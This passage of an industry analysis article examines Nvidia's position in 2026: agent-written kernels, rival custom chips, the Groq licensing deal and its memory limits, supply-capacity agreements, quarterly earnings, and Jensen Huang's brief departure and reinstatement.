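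Kernels may suit agents better than most code does. A computer can check a new kernel's output against the old one's, time both, and keep trying variations without a person watching. Faults that appear only after thousands of chips have been training together for weeks are much harder to find this way. If kernels do suit agents, agents will first make it easier to move inference to rival chips, because inference already depended less on CUDA than training did.

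Nvidia also uses agents to develop CUDA faster, so better tools for everyone need not close the gap in quality between CUDA and rival software, but they do make it cheaper for customers to switch to other chips. A customer who once needed a team of specialists to try another chip may soon be able to try several, and can use the results to bargain with Nvidia even without switching.

### Custom AI chips

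Companies that design their own processors, such as Google with its TPU and Amazon with Trainium, are best placed to leave Nvidia. They control the chip and much of the software that runs on it, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have been writing that software for years.

They also avoid a problem that Keller described to Cutress. The largest cloud companies won't deploy a start-up's chip until the start-up can sell them a million, but they want to see 100,000 in use first, and the customer for 100,000 wants to see 10,000. Google can order large numbers of TPUs for itself from the start. It still buys from Nvidia, and its cloud business was among the first to run Vera Rubin racks.

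Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis now thinks most of the lock-in comes from outside CUDA. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that the biggest gains come from designing the model, the kernels and the chip together. DeepSeek shaped the experts in its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and the model runs poorly on TPUs. Even a perfect translation of the code would not fix that, because the mismatch is in the model. The same effect can work against Nvidia, since a lab that designs its models around TPUs will have trouble running them on GPUs. Patel says OpenAI's models use a smaller share of their parameters for each token than Anthropic's do, which gives the two companies reason to favour different hardware.

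Cutress has compared these chips in his videos, but he does not seem to have written about how much of Nvidia's business he expects them to take. His most detailed written comments on a rival design are about a chip from a former member of Google's TPU team.

### The Groq deal

Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016 after working on the original TPU. On Christmas Eve 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology and that Ross and, in Cutress's words, "almost everyone of note" would join Nvidia. Groq remains an independent company, keeps its intellectual property and continues to run its cloud service. CNBC put the price at $20 billion and reported that Nvidia would also take Groq's physical assets. That price is nearly three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the whole company earlier that year. Cutress kept his own valuation of the deal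 for paying subscribers.

His post explains that the chip, released in 2019, was unusual in having no HBM or other external memory, only 230 megabytes of SRAM. It was cheap to make and gave a single user some of the fastest output on the market. xpu.pub's *What the Heck is a Groq?* explains that running a neural network is a fixed sequence of calculations with no "if this, then that", so Groq's compiler can decide in advance what each part of the chip will do at every tick of the clock. The chip therefore doesn't need the circuits that other processors use to predict, queue and reorder their work.

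The drawback of Groq's chips was their limited memory capacity. Cutress estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters would need ten racks, which would draw more than 100 kilowatts. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fills 609 chips. Groq put eight chips in each node, so the model needs 77 nodes, or about eight in each of ten racks. His estimate therefore holds for 16-bit parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fit on 305 chips in about five racks, with no allowance for users' conversations. Two H100s can hold the 16-bit version and together draw 1.4 kilowatts, although they would generate each user's answers far more slowly.

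Groq designed the chip when language models were much smaller. xpu.pub notes that the typical language model of the early 2020s was BERT, whose 110 million parameters fitted easily in a single node. ChatGPT appeared three months after Groq presented its design at Hot Chips in 2022. Cutress reported that a second chip, due in 2025, was still not on the market.

Nvidia has got around the memory shortage by splitting the work between Rubin GPUs and Groq chips. To produce a token, a model alternates between attention, which uses stored results from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which need only their own parameters. Rubin GPUs handle attention because they have enough memory for the stored results. Groq chips run the feed-forward layers, reading the parameters from SRAM at about seven times the speed of Rubin's memory.

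Peddie writes in *Nvidia's Groq tie-in* that a rack holds 256 of the new Groq 3 chips and stands beside a Vera Rubin rack. The 256 chips have 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would fill more than five such racks at one byte per parameter, if the Groq chips held all of its experts. Nvidia plans a later version that supports 4-bit numbers, which would roughly halve the memory needed.

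Nvidia says the combination produces up to 35 times as many tokens per watt as Blackwell. The comparison is generous because it includes the improvement from Blackwell to Rubin and applies at very high speeds, where GPUs alone are least efficient. Comparing Rubin with and without Groq chips would be fairer. xpu.pub reports that GPU-only racks do as well or better at ordinary speeds. By 1 December, less than a year after the deal, 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera RTX PRO Server Targets x86 CPU Replacement with 200x Throughput* (2026) listed Groq systems as in full production, with CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the customers.

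The deal is evidence for both sides of the argument about Nvidia's lead. Groq, a small company, had found something that GPUs did badly, and Nvidia had no solution ready, either in CUDA or from its engineers. But Groq could not turn its advantage into a large business, and Nvidia had $20 billion to spend on the deal.

### Reserving the supply

TSMC makes the dies for AI processors and mounts them beside stacks of memory. Other companies make the substrate (the layered base that connects the chips to a circuit board), and others test the result. A shortage at any of these steps delays the processor.

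In October 2026 Nvidia agreed to spend billions of dollars on extra capacity at six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. Uko (2026) reported in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that the new supply would arrive in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia (2026) announced more agreements in November, including ones for substrates from Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Cutress does not appear to have written about these agreements.

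They make it harder for a smaller company to grow quickly, however good its software is. The barrier is lower for Google and Amazon, which can also pay suppliers to expand. Nvidia takes on risk too. The H20 restrictions of 2025 left it with unneeded stock and orders for one product, and a general fall in demand would leave it with much larger obligations.

### Nvidia in late 2026

Demand has not yet fallen. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter it reported on 17 November was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. Patience attributes nearly $20 billion of that to Vera Rubin, in its first quarter of shipments. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the largest cloud companies got the new racks into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its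 next financial year.

CUDA may stop customers from choosing another chip, but some of that growth depends on customers who have to borrow to pay for their orders. Sales to smaller AI cloud companies and to industrial and enterprise buyers rose 195% to $47.5 billion, or 41% of the total. Nscale, one of these cloud companies, cannot cancel its Nvidia orders. Its debt rose from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months, and it has told regulators that it must raise more money to meet its 2027 obligations. Nvidia has committed $2 billion in financing to Nscale and lost $1.8 billion that quarter on its investments in private companies.

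The results came five days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, told investors that Huang had left after disclosures about private conduct that the company judged to have broken its rules, and that the board did not intend to bring him back. The board then voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump had publicly called for his return the day before. No comment by Cutress on the results or on Huang's departure and return has been found.

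Kerravala wrote during Huang's absence that Nvidia had shown it could operate without its founder, but not who would decide its direction. Eleven days were too few to show that, because the quarter had ended before he left and Nvidia had already set its plans for new chips up to 2028. Independent directors are still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang, as Nvidia confirmed when it reinstated him. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but told the company to continue investigating its compliance with export controls.
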